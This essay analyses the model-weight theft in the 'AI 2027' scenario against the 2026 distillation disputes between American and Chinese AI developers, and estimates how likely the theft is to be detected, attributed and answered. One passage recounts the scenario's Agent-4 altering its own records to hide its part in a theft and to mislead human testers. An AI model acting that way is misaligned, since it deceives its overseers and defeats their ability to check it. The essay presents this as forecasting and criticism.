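If an advance is worth six months and has an even chance of being stolen, the United States still gains more than five months on average when a shortage of chips limits China to a quarter of the research benefit. If the benefit is mainly in hacking, a thief needs far fewer chips and can use nearly all of it, so the average gain falls to about three months, and there is an even chance that Chinese hackers have the same tool as American ones. The argument against racing is therefore much stronger for models whose main danger is in cyberattacks or weapons work than for models that mainly speed up research.

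The officials in *AI 2027* respond to poor security by improving it while OpenBrain carries on at full speed. That response is less convincing for the first months after the theft, because Agent-3 arrives about a month after Agent-2 is stolen, well before Dean expects the company's weights to reach even SL4. Until they reach it, OpenBrain would be building better models than the one it had just lost, behind defences that had improved only a little.

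## The nearest real case: the distillation of American models in 2026

No government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. The nearest real case is distillation. During 2026, American companies and then the US government accused Chinese developers of training their models on millions of answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini. The accusers had to notice the copying, decide who was responsible and choose a response, as the Americans in *AI 2027* do after China steals Agent-2.

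| Date in 2026 | Days since Anthropic's disclosure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 0 | Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax; OpenAI accuses DeepSeek the same month |
| 23 April | 59 | A White House memo blames entities based mainly in China |
| 16 July | 143 | Moonshot releases its Kimi K3 model |
| 21–22 July | 148–149 | The Treasury Secretary threatens sanctions; the White House science adviser accuses Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable 5 |
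| 27 July | 154 | China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusations |
| 8 September | 197 | Three American agencies name six Chinese companies |
| 19 November | 269 | New limits on Chinese use of overseas data centres take effect |
| 20 November | 270 | Two House committee chairmen publish a report on Chinese AI models |

### How long detection took

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, who mixed their requests with those of ordinary customers. A single request could look harmless, but Anthropic recognised the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar requests, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

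Anthropic did not publish when each campaign began or when it noticed. In September, the American agencies gave rough starting dates, which The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists by company. The time between those dates and the public accusations is the longest that detection could have taken.

| Developer | When the copying began | Public accusation | Longest possible delay |
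|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 | January 2025, by White House AI adviser David Sacks | A few months |
| Moonshot, for its earlier Kimi models | Mid-2025 | February 2026, by Anthropic | About eight months |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | By June 2026, by Anthropic | About eight months |
| Moonshot, copying Fable 5 | June 2026 at the earliest | 22 July 2026, by the White House | About six weeks |

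The real delays were probably shorter, because a company may know about copying for months before it accuses anyone. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft's researchers saw people apparently linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. Anthropic caught MiniMax during its campaign, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. These companies did fairly well compared with Google, which took about 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's uploads. But none of them is known to have caught a campaign on its first day, even though every request went through their own servers.

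The developers also could not see every use of their models. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' requests or the model's answers with the developer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that a campaign spread over several such services leaves each company with only a fragment of the evidence. The same problem could arise with a weight theft. Anthropic is adding computing capacity at several providers, so the first sign of a theft might appear in another company's records.

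By September Anthropic had observed nearly 200 million suspect exchanges, about twelve times its February figure, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the September count covers Alibaba and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) as well as Moonshot. But if the agencies are right that Moonshot copied Fable 5, which came out in June, Anthropic's public accusation in February did not stop Moonshot.

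### Who ran the accounts, and what they gained

Anthropic had strong evidence about who was behind the accounts. It traced some to particular DeepSeek researchers, matched details of the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that the timing of MiniMax's campaign fit the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their services. Investigators rarely get this much evidence after a break-in, because intruders don't leave account or payment records.

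The accuser collected the evidence, which weakens the case. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, notes that attribution had so far relied on the victims' own investigations. He wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or another independent body, to be able to verify an accusation before Washington punishes a foreign company for it. His concern is fair because Anthropic competes with Moonshot for customers. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which issued the September advisory, do not compete with Moonshot, but they probably relied on the companies for much of the account detail.

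Showing that the answers went into a particular model is much harder. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 on a large scale, and he linked this to Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 contained Fable's answers, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot would have had time to use them. A day earlier Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the government was "finding watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. That sounds like the resemblance tests investigators could run on a suspected copy of Agent-2, but a resemblance to some American model would not show that K3 came from Fable.

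Anthropic published Fable 5's system card, which reports its safety tests, on 9 June, and Moonshot released K3 37 days later, on 16 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot had very probably begun its basic training, the longest and most expensive stage, before Fable came out. Another model's answers are most useful in the shorter final stage, when a developer refines how the model does particular tasks. Distillers can also switch to a new model quickly. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. So Moonshot could have used Fable in the last few weeks of work on K3, but Fable is unlikely to have been the main source of K3's ability. Moonshot also had older Claude models to draw on. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies accused Moonshot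 of distilling 18 American models for K2 and K3.

*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, treats the short gap between Chinese and American releases as evidence of innocence. This is weak evidence, since distillation could itself shorten the gap. The ministry also called the accusations baseless and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

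Moonshot's denial was fairly narrow. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's improvements came from original changes to the model's architecture, which could be true even if its staff had also sent Claude millions of questions. In November a person familiar with the company told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed its development, and that it had started distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's were getting harder to use. If this person is right, Moonshot relies on distillation, but how much of K3's performance came from it remains unclear.

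According to CNAS, outsiders cannot measure how much distillation helped a Chinese model because they would have to train the model twice, with and without the distilled data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and they have neither the model's training data nor the full set of distilled answers. Comparing strengths and weaknesses does not help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than in abstract puzzles, but that could be because they copied American models or because their developers concentrated on the skills that customers pay for.

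CNAS still thinks the copying mattered a great deal, partly because of its volume. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contain 150 to 400 billion tokens. One of the datasets behind DeepSeek's R1 model had about 6.4 billion. CNAS concludes that even a third of the total would be orders of magnitude larger than that dataset, but a third would be only about 8 to 21 times as large. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's exchanges contain 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than that one dataset. The February figures are good evidence of heavy copying by MiniMax and Moonshot, but they do little to explain DeepSeek's success.

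Fedasiuk favours sanctions but thinks Washington overrates distillation. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in how DeepSeek trained it, and expects a crackdown to slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

The agencies were cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to CyberScoop, they described the practice as one that political leaders tacitly encourage but do not direct. By then, American intelligence had been able to study the campaigns for well over a year, and the companies could supply names and account records. In *AI 2027*, the President is sure of the Chinese state's role within weeks.

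### What the law forbids

Distillation is normal in the industry. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google's Gemini Flash models, which Google distils from its own larger models to give customers a cheaper option. Academics also distil commercial models for research. Training on another model's answers is not wrong in itself, so an accusation has to rest on how a company got them.

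American copyright law requires a human author, so nobody owns the copyright in Claude's answers, and Fedasiuk calls "intellectual property theft" a legally doubtful description of distillation. He prefers trade secret law. Although companies sell their models' answers to the public, he argues that the behaviour of the whole model is still a secret, because nobody could learn it from a single answer and a rival can extract it only by asking millions of questions under false pretences. Just Security regards the question as unsettled.

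Fraud looks like the stronger charge. Breaking a company's terms of service is usually a civil matter, but using false identities and building systems to get around a company's controls could violate the wire fraud law or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Prosecution would be difficult in practice because the accused are in China, where American prosecutors cannot reach them.

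The government needs much less evidence to restrict a company's trade. The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List if there is "reasonable cause to believe" that the company is acting against American security interests. Sellers then need a licence to supply it with American technology. Just Security argues that the record on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already meets that standard, and proposes listing them first and imposing full financial sanctions only if the copying continues.

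The accused companies can also point to the accusers' own record. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over training on pirated books. Fedasiuk replies that authors could sue Anthropic in an American court and win a settlement, but no court will make Moonshot pay Anthropic.

None of these doubts would apply to someone who copied a model's weights from a data centre. The jury that convicted Ding did not need a new definition of secrecy to cover Google's internal files. American officials could call a weight theft a crime from the first day, but they might still be unable to prove that Beijing had ordered it.

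### Nine months of responses

Eadicicco reports in *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign* that the White House memo of 23 April promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate, develop good practice for defending models, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Lawfare, a site on national security law, welcomed the quick reaction but was "underwhelmed" by the promised actions. TechRadar reported that the State Department also sent its diplomats a cable that spring, telling them to raise the matter with foreign governments and mentioning DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

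Congress had already begun working on penalties. The House's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would direct the government to identify offenders and consider adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist or using emergency economic powers against them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously the day before the White House memo.

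Washington's tone changed in July, apparently because of the release of K3, a Chinese model that performed very well in coding and reasoning. The Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions five days after the release. Washington had taken two months to respond with a memo when Anthropic disclosed that Moonshot had run 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through hundreds of fake accounts. The timing resembles the AI Futures Project's later scenario, in which the President responds to DeepCent's sudden progress without knowing of the theft. A government may react more strongly to a rival's visible success than to evidence of copying.

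The threat came too late to affect K3, which Moonshot had already released as an open-weight model that anyone can download. Open weights "cannot be unreleased", as Fedasiuk put it in early August. He argued for sanctions to deter the next campaign.

American businesses were also using the Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one of Moonshot's, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, and Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. China's Ministry of Commerce cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked Washington not to cut off their access. The administration tried to satisfy both sides by accusing Moonshot of covert copying while supporting open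 models and legitimate distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this position could allow action against particular Chinese companies without broad limits on open models.

The September advisory's technical advice to companies included subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way of knowing. A company can accept that risk when a mistake makes a customer's answers somewhat less accurate. The President in *AI 2027* also risks acting on a false alarm when he orders sabotage.

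Washington does not appear to have sanctioned any Chinese AI company for distillation by early December. The House report of 20 November, published nearly four months after Bessent's threat, still had a section recommending ways to penalise it. The Commerce Department had put Z.AI on the Entity List in January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's armed forces. Washington's October sanctions concerned Ding's case.

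The administration probably held back for diplomatic reasons. The April memo came shortly before President Trump was due in Beijing, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) suggested that the accusation could complicate the trip. In September the agencies published their advisory, and later that month the two governments announced their channel for AI incidents. China could also retaliate, and Just Security considers its limits on exports of critical minerals the most serious of its options, because the United States has little capacity to process heavy rare earths. These considerations would still apply if China stole a model's weights, and a theft from one company might not outweigh them.

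#### Was the chip rule an answer to distillation?

The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November requires a licence for many arrangements that give Chinese companies computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad, starting at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. It also requires licences to ship advanced American chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies.

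Distillation was probably a minor reason for the rule. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had been looking into Chinese companies' access to chips abroad for months before K3 appeared. The rule also applies to a Chinese company whether or not it has ever copied an American model. But in July Kratsios accused Moonshot of both distilling Fable and using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, probably to train its models, so K3 may have made the rule more urgent. Anthropic had also argued in February that large-scale distillation takes advanced chips, which gives officials who worry about copying another reason to restrict them.

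If the rule counts as a response, it came 269 days after Anthropic's disclosure and 120 days after Kratsios's accusation. The US government took 123 days to formally attribute the SolarWinds hack and 139 days to issue its joint statement on the Microsoft Exchange hack. In *AI 2027*, the President orders cyberattacks within a few weeks.

### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

Reuters reported on 26 November that Z.AI had missed its November target for releasing its next flagship, GLM-5.5. The model has roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times as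 large.

Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. On that schedule the next, K4, would come in about January 2027, but a person familiar with the company's operations thought it could slip to the middle of that year. Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. It had reportedly already given up a $150 million deal for advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

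These accounts come from unnamed people, and neither company had confirmed them. Engineers also miss deadlines for ordinary reasons, and a late company may want to blame Washington. Still, both companies reportedly had the same kinds of difficulty under the same pressures, which makes the effect fairly believable.

Most of the delay up to late November must have come from the American companies' defences, because the chip rule had been in force for only a week. Its full effect would come later. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some operators already supplying Chinese customers had until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the Commerce Department would consider requests case by case. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that action against distillation works sooner, because it affects how existing models are refined, while the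 limits on computing do more damage to the long training runs behind new flagships.

The defences worked without anyone establishing who was to blame. Anthropic could close a suspicious account long before the White House reached a view about Beijing's role, whether the account belonged to Moonshot, a reseller or a student. OpenBrain's security improvements after the theft of Agent-2 have the same advantage.

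The Chinese companies also adapted. Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models, looked for more computing power in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but expects the switch to domestic chips to make Chinese developers less vulnerable to American controls over time. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, Washington's strongest measure of 2026 will be a much weaker response to any later theft.

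### What carries over to stolen weights

Some differences make a weight theft easier to respond to than distillation. Distillation happened gradually, over many exchanges, and officials could treat it as a trade problem that had been getting worse since 2024. Copying the weights is a single event with a date, and plainly a crime. A President who learned of it the morning it happened would be under more pressure to act than one who read about 16 million exchanges.

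Weight theft could also leave less evidence than distillation. Distillers leave accounts, payments and a record of every question, while a thief with an insider's help might leave only a gap in the logs. Distillation also shows up in products. K3 was available to anyone, so American researchers could test it and argue about it. DeepCent, however, could use Agent-2 for research inside its own data centre for months without releasing anything.

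A cap on outgoing data, OpenBrain's quickest defence, would not have helped against distillation, because a company that sells answers has to send them out. At Lambert's rate, 200 million exchanges would contain roughly 2 to 5 trillion tokens. If a token takes up about four bytes, that is 7.5 to 20 terabytes, several times the size of Agent-2's file, and all of it could leave as ordinary replies to customers.

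Despite that volume, distillers got less than a thief would. They got examples of what Claude can do in the areas they had asked about, and then had to train their own models on them with their own chips. Chinese models stayed about half a year behind through most of 2026. A thief who copied the weights would have the whole model, including skills nobody had asked about. The difference may be smaller in hacking. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee cited an American developer's finding that Z.AI's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen were arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, and nobody has shown how much of that skill came from distillation. But a foreign government that mainly wanted a hacking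 tool might not need to steal a model's weights.

Blocking accounts was the measure that worked best against distillation in 2026, but it would not stop a company from using stolen weights. When Anthropic blocked an account, the distiller lost access to further answers and to every later model. DeepCent's copy of Agent-2 would keep running even if OpenBrain closed every account. Washington would have to rely on slower measures such as limits on chips, which might barely affect a company that already had its chips in a guarded state zone.

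## How clear a trigger the theft would be

The dispute over distillation ran for nine months, and officials, companies and researchers disagreed at almost every step. In *AI 2027*, the same steps take a few weeks and nobody disagrees. An alarm goes off, the signs point to a state, and the President retaliates against China. How often a real theft would unfold this cleanly depends on how likely each step is given the one before it.

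### The odds along the chain

The chance that a theft follows the clean plot is the product of three probabilities: that the theft is discovered within a month, that it is then blamed confidently and correctly, and that a strong response follows. A strong response means sabotage, sanctions or a show of force, not just better security at the company. The table calculates the probability of every branch for a cautious and a generous set of values. Both sets are invented because there are no confirmed cases to estimate from, so the table shows only how the probabilities combine.

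| Outcome of the theft | Cautious values (50%, 60%, 40%) | Generous values (80%, 80%, 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody finds it within a month | 50% | 20% |
| Found, but no confident and correct blame | 20% | 16% |
| Found and blamed, weak answer | 18% | 26% |
| Found, blamed and strongly answered | 12% | 38% |

With the cautious values, about one theft in eight follows the clean plot, and half go unnoticed for at least a month. With the generous values, the clean plot is the most likely of the four outcomes, but it still happens less than half the time.

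Discovery accounts for the largest part of the difference. Raising it alone from 50% to 80% lifts the probability of the clean plot from 12% to 19%, compared with 18% for raising only the answer and 16% for raising only the blame. Discovery ranks first because its range is the widest. If each link is instead raised separately by ten percentage points, the answer matters most because it starts lowest, and raising it brings the result to 15%.

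For a crude, fast theft, the earlier estimates give the clean plot a 16% chance, near the bottom of the range. They assume a 60% chance of prompt discovery, an 80% chance that Washington privately blames China and a one-in-three chance of a cyber operation against DeepCent. Requiring the plot to include ships around Taiwan would lower the figure further.

### Loud thefts and quiet ones

Multiplying the links gives the right answer only if each value is conditional on the step before it. This is easy to forget, because the links are not independent. When thieves move a whole file in one night and switch off the monitors, the company is more likely to notice, and investigators also have fresher evidence about who did it. Suppose that half of all thefts are loud and half are quiet:

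| Kind of theft | Found within a month | Blamed, given found | Strongly answered, given blamed | Clean plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 80% | 80% | 40% | 26% |
| Quiet | 20% | 40% | 40% | 3% |

Across both kinds, the average chance of discovery is 50% and the average chance of blame is 60%. These match the earlier cautious values, whose full product is 12%. The last column averages about 14% because four out of five discovered thefts are loud, and loud thefts are easier to attribute. Investigators therefore identify the right culprit in 72% of discovered thefts.

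That correction is small compared with the gap between the two rows. About one in four loud thefts follows the clean plot, versus one in thirty quiet thefts. Much of the disagreement about whether the plot of *AI 2027* is realistic is therefore over which kind of theft Beijing would choose.

Blame and response also affect each other. A source inside DeepCent would make officials surer of the culprit but less willing to act. A President who already wanted to hit China might settle for weaker evidence, which would raise the chances of both a strong response and punishing the wrong country.

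### Other ways the story could go

If nobody finds the theft, Washington makes decisions based on false information, as it does in the AI Futures Project's later scenario. In late October 2027, the Department of Energy has Agent-4 and a rival company's model test each other. Agent-4 has already altered its records, including those that show its part in its own theft, so the results look ambiguous to the human scientists. The President decides that he cannot let a model run if it is more likely than not to be hostile, and orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. He does not know that DeepCent has a copy and has used it throughout its research. A writer who uses this version loses the dramatic morning in February, because the consequences arrive months later and the characters misunderstand their cause.

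If officials suspected a theft but could not prove it, escalation would be slower. OpenBrain might find a gap in its logs while an analyst in Washington thinks that DeepCent is improving too fast. The company could tighten its security on that basis, but the President would struggle to justify sabotage, and each faction around him would interpret the evidence as it liked. The dispute over Kimi K3 went roughly this way. Suspicion can also turn into certainty much later, for example if a defector talks or DeepCent releases a model that closely resembles Agent-2, and the crisis would start only then.

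Washington might also know about the theft and keep quiet, with the President taking no visible action so that he can keep watching DeepCent through his source. Beijing would then believe it had got away with the theft and might try again, and allies would see new American demands for no apparent reason. A leak could later trigger the escalation, as the alarm does in the published story. *AI 2027* includes a similar leak in October 2027, when a whistleblower gives the New York Times a memo about Agent-4's hostility and Congress subpoenas officials and company executives.

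Blaming the wrong party would leave the conflict with the thief unresolved and start another. If Russia had the file and the President sabotaged DeepCent, Russia would keep the model and Beijing would face an attack it had not provoked. Hardly anyone in Washington would believe Beijing's truthful denials. The response would also be unsuited to the actual thief, since players in Smith and colleagues' exercise favoured incompatible measures depending on whom they blamed. If the mistake came out later, the next American accusation would be less credible, even if it was right.

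The branch where Washington blames the right country but does little has the most precedents. This happened after the theft of federal personnel records in 2015 and the Microsoft Exchange hack in 2021. The theft of the weights would still shrink the American lead and put officials on OpenBrain's security team, but the two governments would carry on much as before. Beijing would have less reason to hold back from a second attempt, and the scenario would need some other event to bring the two countries into confrontation.

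### Why authors write the clean version

A scenario can follow only one path, so a writer who gives the clean plot a 12% chance must either write it as though it happened or leave it out. The method of choosing the path also matters. The *AI 2027* team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), AI safety researcher Max Harms, speaking only for himself, describes this method as imagining the most plausible next step each time. He warns that it leads to the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect projects to go more smoothly than they do.

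Choosing the more likely outcome at each step can produce an unlikely story. Suppose a theft has a 55% chance of being discovered within a month. If so, Washington has a 60% chance of blaming the right country, and then a 60% chance of responding weakly. A writer who picks the more likely outcome each time will describe a theft that Washington discovers, blames on China and answers weakly. That whole sequence has only about a 20% chance of happening, compared with a 45% chance that nobody discovers the theft within a month. The comparison is a little unfair, because the undiscovered theft would also split into many different stories once the writer added detail. But each added step makes the story less likely, and readers may not notice because every event seems reasonable.

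Visible events are also more useful to a writer. An unnoticed theft changes only what DeepCent does, but the alarm in February also gives something new to do to the company's leaders, the President, the military and the hackers the President sends against DeepCent.

The plot needs DeepCent to have a good research model in any case. In the exchange published as *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a defender of the scenario points out that China would be very unlikely to hand its coding to American AI agents, and even less likely to get access to unreleased ones unless it stole them. The theft therefore narrows the gap between the two companies and also starts the confrontation between their governments, though only the confrontation depends on someone noticing the theft.

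### The exercises begin after the theft

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists "more than a dozen" exercises in its credits and "over 30 iterations" further down. The counts probably differ because the team kept running exercises. A session takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

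Play starts in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human, and China has already stolen the weights and can run its own version. Read literally, this gives China more than the published story does, because the first such coder there is Agent-3, which China never steals. The team starts here because it is the last period in the scenario that they consider anywhere near a robust prediction. They doubt that governments will intervene in a major way before someone automates research engineering, or that any company will soon be secure enough to stop China from stealing its weights.

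The players therefore learn about the theft from their briefing. They do not have to notice it or weigh evidence against anyone, so the game tests only the last two links, the response and the race. The pace of the game also leaves little time for attribution. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, an AI researcher who took part, describes a session in which AI improved at the speed in the forecast and each half-hour round stood for a few months. The US government took 123 days to formally attribute the SolarWinds operation to Russia, a delay that would fit into about one round of the game.

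No two sessions of the game go the same way. Most end with superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. In some, the governments do so little that power passes to the leading company. The AI Futures Project reports that cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few sessions end in a world war.

Although the unbroken run of cyberattacks looks like strong support for the scenario's retaliation, the exercises are better evidence that players in this situation use cyber operations than that the theft makes them do so. Every session starts with China holding stolen weights, so none shows what the same players would have done without a theft. The summary also does not specify who attacks whom, so some of the attacks may be Chinese, or the work of the AI itself. In the historical record, Washington has rarely retaliated this way in public. The difference could also arise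 because the AI in the game is far more powerful than anything in the historical cases, or because players have one afternoon, face no consequences for rashness and may not want to spend a turn waiting.

Secrets worked differently in the first version of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-play about AI from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Participants could act openly or in secret, and an expert facilitator narrated the results, so whether anyone caught a secret operation would have depended on the facilitator's judgment. The designers later wrote rules for resolving actions and generating random events, which made sessions more consistent and required less expertise from the facilitator.

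Other people's games have since used the clean version as a starting point. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, built a game for a retreat, based on a timeline inspired by *AI 2027*. In the timeline's entry for early 2027, China steals weights in a two-hour cyberattack and the United States authorises cyber operations in return. An AI game master narrates the results without using dice. The introduction presents the timeline as the trajectory the world is on, whereas Kokotajlo and his colleagues had called *AI 2027* one of many possible futures.

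### The authors' defence

The strongest point in the team's favour is that their scenario explains why the theft is conspicuous. Beijing expects only one chance and wants a current model, so it puts speed ahead of secrecy. On the invented numbers above, a conspicuous theft follows the clean plot about eight times as often as a quiet one. A critic who wants to show that the plot is unlikely has to argue that Beijing could get Agent-2 quietly and would be willing to wait for it. That may well be right, but it is a narrower claim than saying the team takes detection for granted.

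The team also knows that a theft can go undetected, as the theft of Agent-4 does in the scenario their project published later. They seem to have thought about detection case by case.

The President in AI 2027 also does not overreact by the standards of the genre. He leaves OpenBrain in private hands, and his cyberattacks do not stop DeepCent from getting Agent-2 running. A writer who wanted the theft to justify drastic action could easily have made his response more successful.

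Finally, they hedge the story as a whole. They call the task impossible, comparing it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, and they consider their forecast much less grounded after 2026. The February theft falls just after that point. They explored other branches while writing, and offered $2,500 for a good alternative scenario and at least $250 to anyone who changed their minds on an important forecast. They also linked to an alternate branch by David Abecassis, who gave early feedback. This answers the charge of false certainty about the future in general, but it does less for the theft, because readers are left with the word "unmistakable" and no figure for how likely such clear evidence would be.

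### Critics of the story's Washington and Beijing

Harms admires the scenario but finds it "unrealistically smooth". He expects wars, tariffs and scandals to interrupt it, though he accepts that adding any particular one would make the story less likely. His strongest doubts about February 2027 are about Trump, whom he considers wildly unpredictable. He calls the picture of a leader who defers to his advisers too sane, and can imagine Trump doing nothing, especially if something else has his attention. He also doesn't believe AI could be the whole administration's second priority by then, though it might be the Pentagon's.

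Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, gives a reason to expect more attention from the top. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he argues that hacking will be one of the first AI skills to matter between countries, because AI is improving especially fast at coding, hackers need no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He expects intense pressure on governments to step in once AI masters cyberwarfare. Much of the official alarm in 2026 was about models that could break into systems, which supports his argument. But Alexander predicts only pressure, and Harms's point is that nobody knows what this President does under pressure. If anything, the AI Futures Project has moved away from Harms here, since its later scenario assumes a government that reacts somewhat more competently than in the original.

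Harms thinks China's leaders like being fast followers and will happily use spies to take training methods, but will be less keen to use up intelligence operatives on stealing weights. He therefore doubts China will have taken Agent-2 by February 2027. He had also expected that anyone who wanted a model like Agent-1 could download an equivalent free within a few months. Later evidence partly supports him, because a steady leak of methods may be worth more to China each month than a single model. However, American companies have kept some of their best hacking models from general release, which counts against his view.

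He does not think the point matters much to the story. If China had begun nationalising its laboratories instead, American intelligence could detect that, and it might provoke a similar reaction in Washington. This problem is separate from doubts about detection. If a Chinese building programme or a sudden jump in DeepCent's ability could set off the same response, the theft is only one of several possible triggers, and a forecaster should give more weight to the state of the rivalry than to the odds of any one trigger. Harms also objected to a single American front-runner with its rivals well behind. The later scenario, which puts two American rivals a month behind OpenBrain, largely meets that objection.

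#### A warning about China?

SE Gyges, another critic, is more interested in what readers take from the story. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* criticizes the scenario for making the arms race with a Chinese company its main plot and giving only American AI a chance of being safe, so that worries about safety and about beating China become the same worry. As evidence, Gyges cites Vice President JD Vance, who told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

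The scenario's defender replies that it explicitly disclaims any recommendation, and that what matters is whether the first superintelligence is safe, whoever builds it. Another commenter reads Vance more kindly, arguing that it was good news for a Vice President not to dismiss a pause outright when Washington had treated new technology as a contest with China for over a decade. Both readings fit what Vance said, since he took the danger seriously enough to hesitate and gave China as his reason for hesitating.

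Gyges's complaint matters in practice because officials who have absorbed the clean version of the theft plot may expect a real theft to look like it. They could blame China too quickly for something ambiguous, or act too slowly on a theft that lacks the obvious signs. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues more broadly that technology companies have used the race with China to win export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation, and that the idea of the race may rest on misconceptions. It quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The article is not about this scenario, but it gives a reason to check who gains when a company reports that China has stolen its model weights.

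Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes a related criticism of a later scenario, whose plan for cooperation he says gives each country the other's strengths. America gets Chinese-style command over industry, and China gets American-style openness to auditors. *AI 2027* mostly avoids this. Beijing concentrates chips and researchers by decree, while the White House works through a contract and worries about damaging a valuable company. The scenario comes closest to the problem in the speed of the American response. The alarm, the report to the White House, the decision and the cyberattacks follow one another without an argument between agencies, which is easier to believe of a very centralised government than of Washington.

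### Writing the theft better

The simplest improvement is to give separate dates for when the theft happens, when it is discovered, when officials decide who did it, and when they respond. The table does this for the February theft. The right-hand column is one possible version, no more likely than many others.

| What to state | In *AI 2027* | A version with separate dates |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | February 2027 | 11 February |
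| Discovery | The same morning, by an AI monitor | 2 May, in stored logs, after a tip from an intelligence agency |
| Blame | At once, from "unmistakable" signs | 20 June; two agencies are confident that it was China and a third is unsure |
| Who knows | Company leaders and the White House | The same people, plus one ally |
| Response | Cyberattacks within weeks | New security in May, a decision on retaliation in July |

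Dating the theft, its discovery and the sabotage separately shows consequences that are easy to miss with a single date. OpenBrain builds Agent-3 in March. If the company learns of the theft only in May, Agent-3 spends its first two months behind the old defences, and Beijing, which thought it had one chance to steal a model, has a second. If the sabotage comes in July, DeepCent will already have been using Agent-2 for months.

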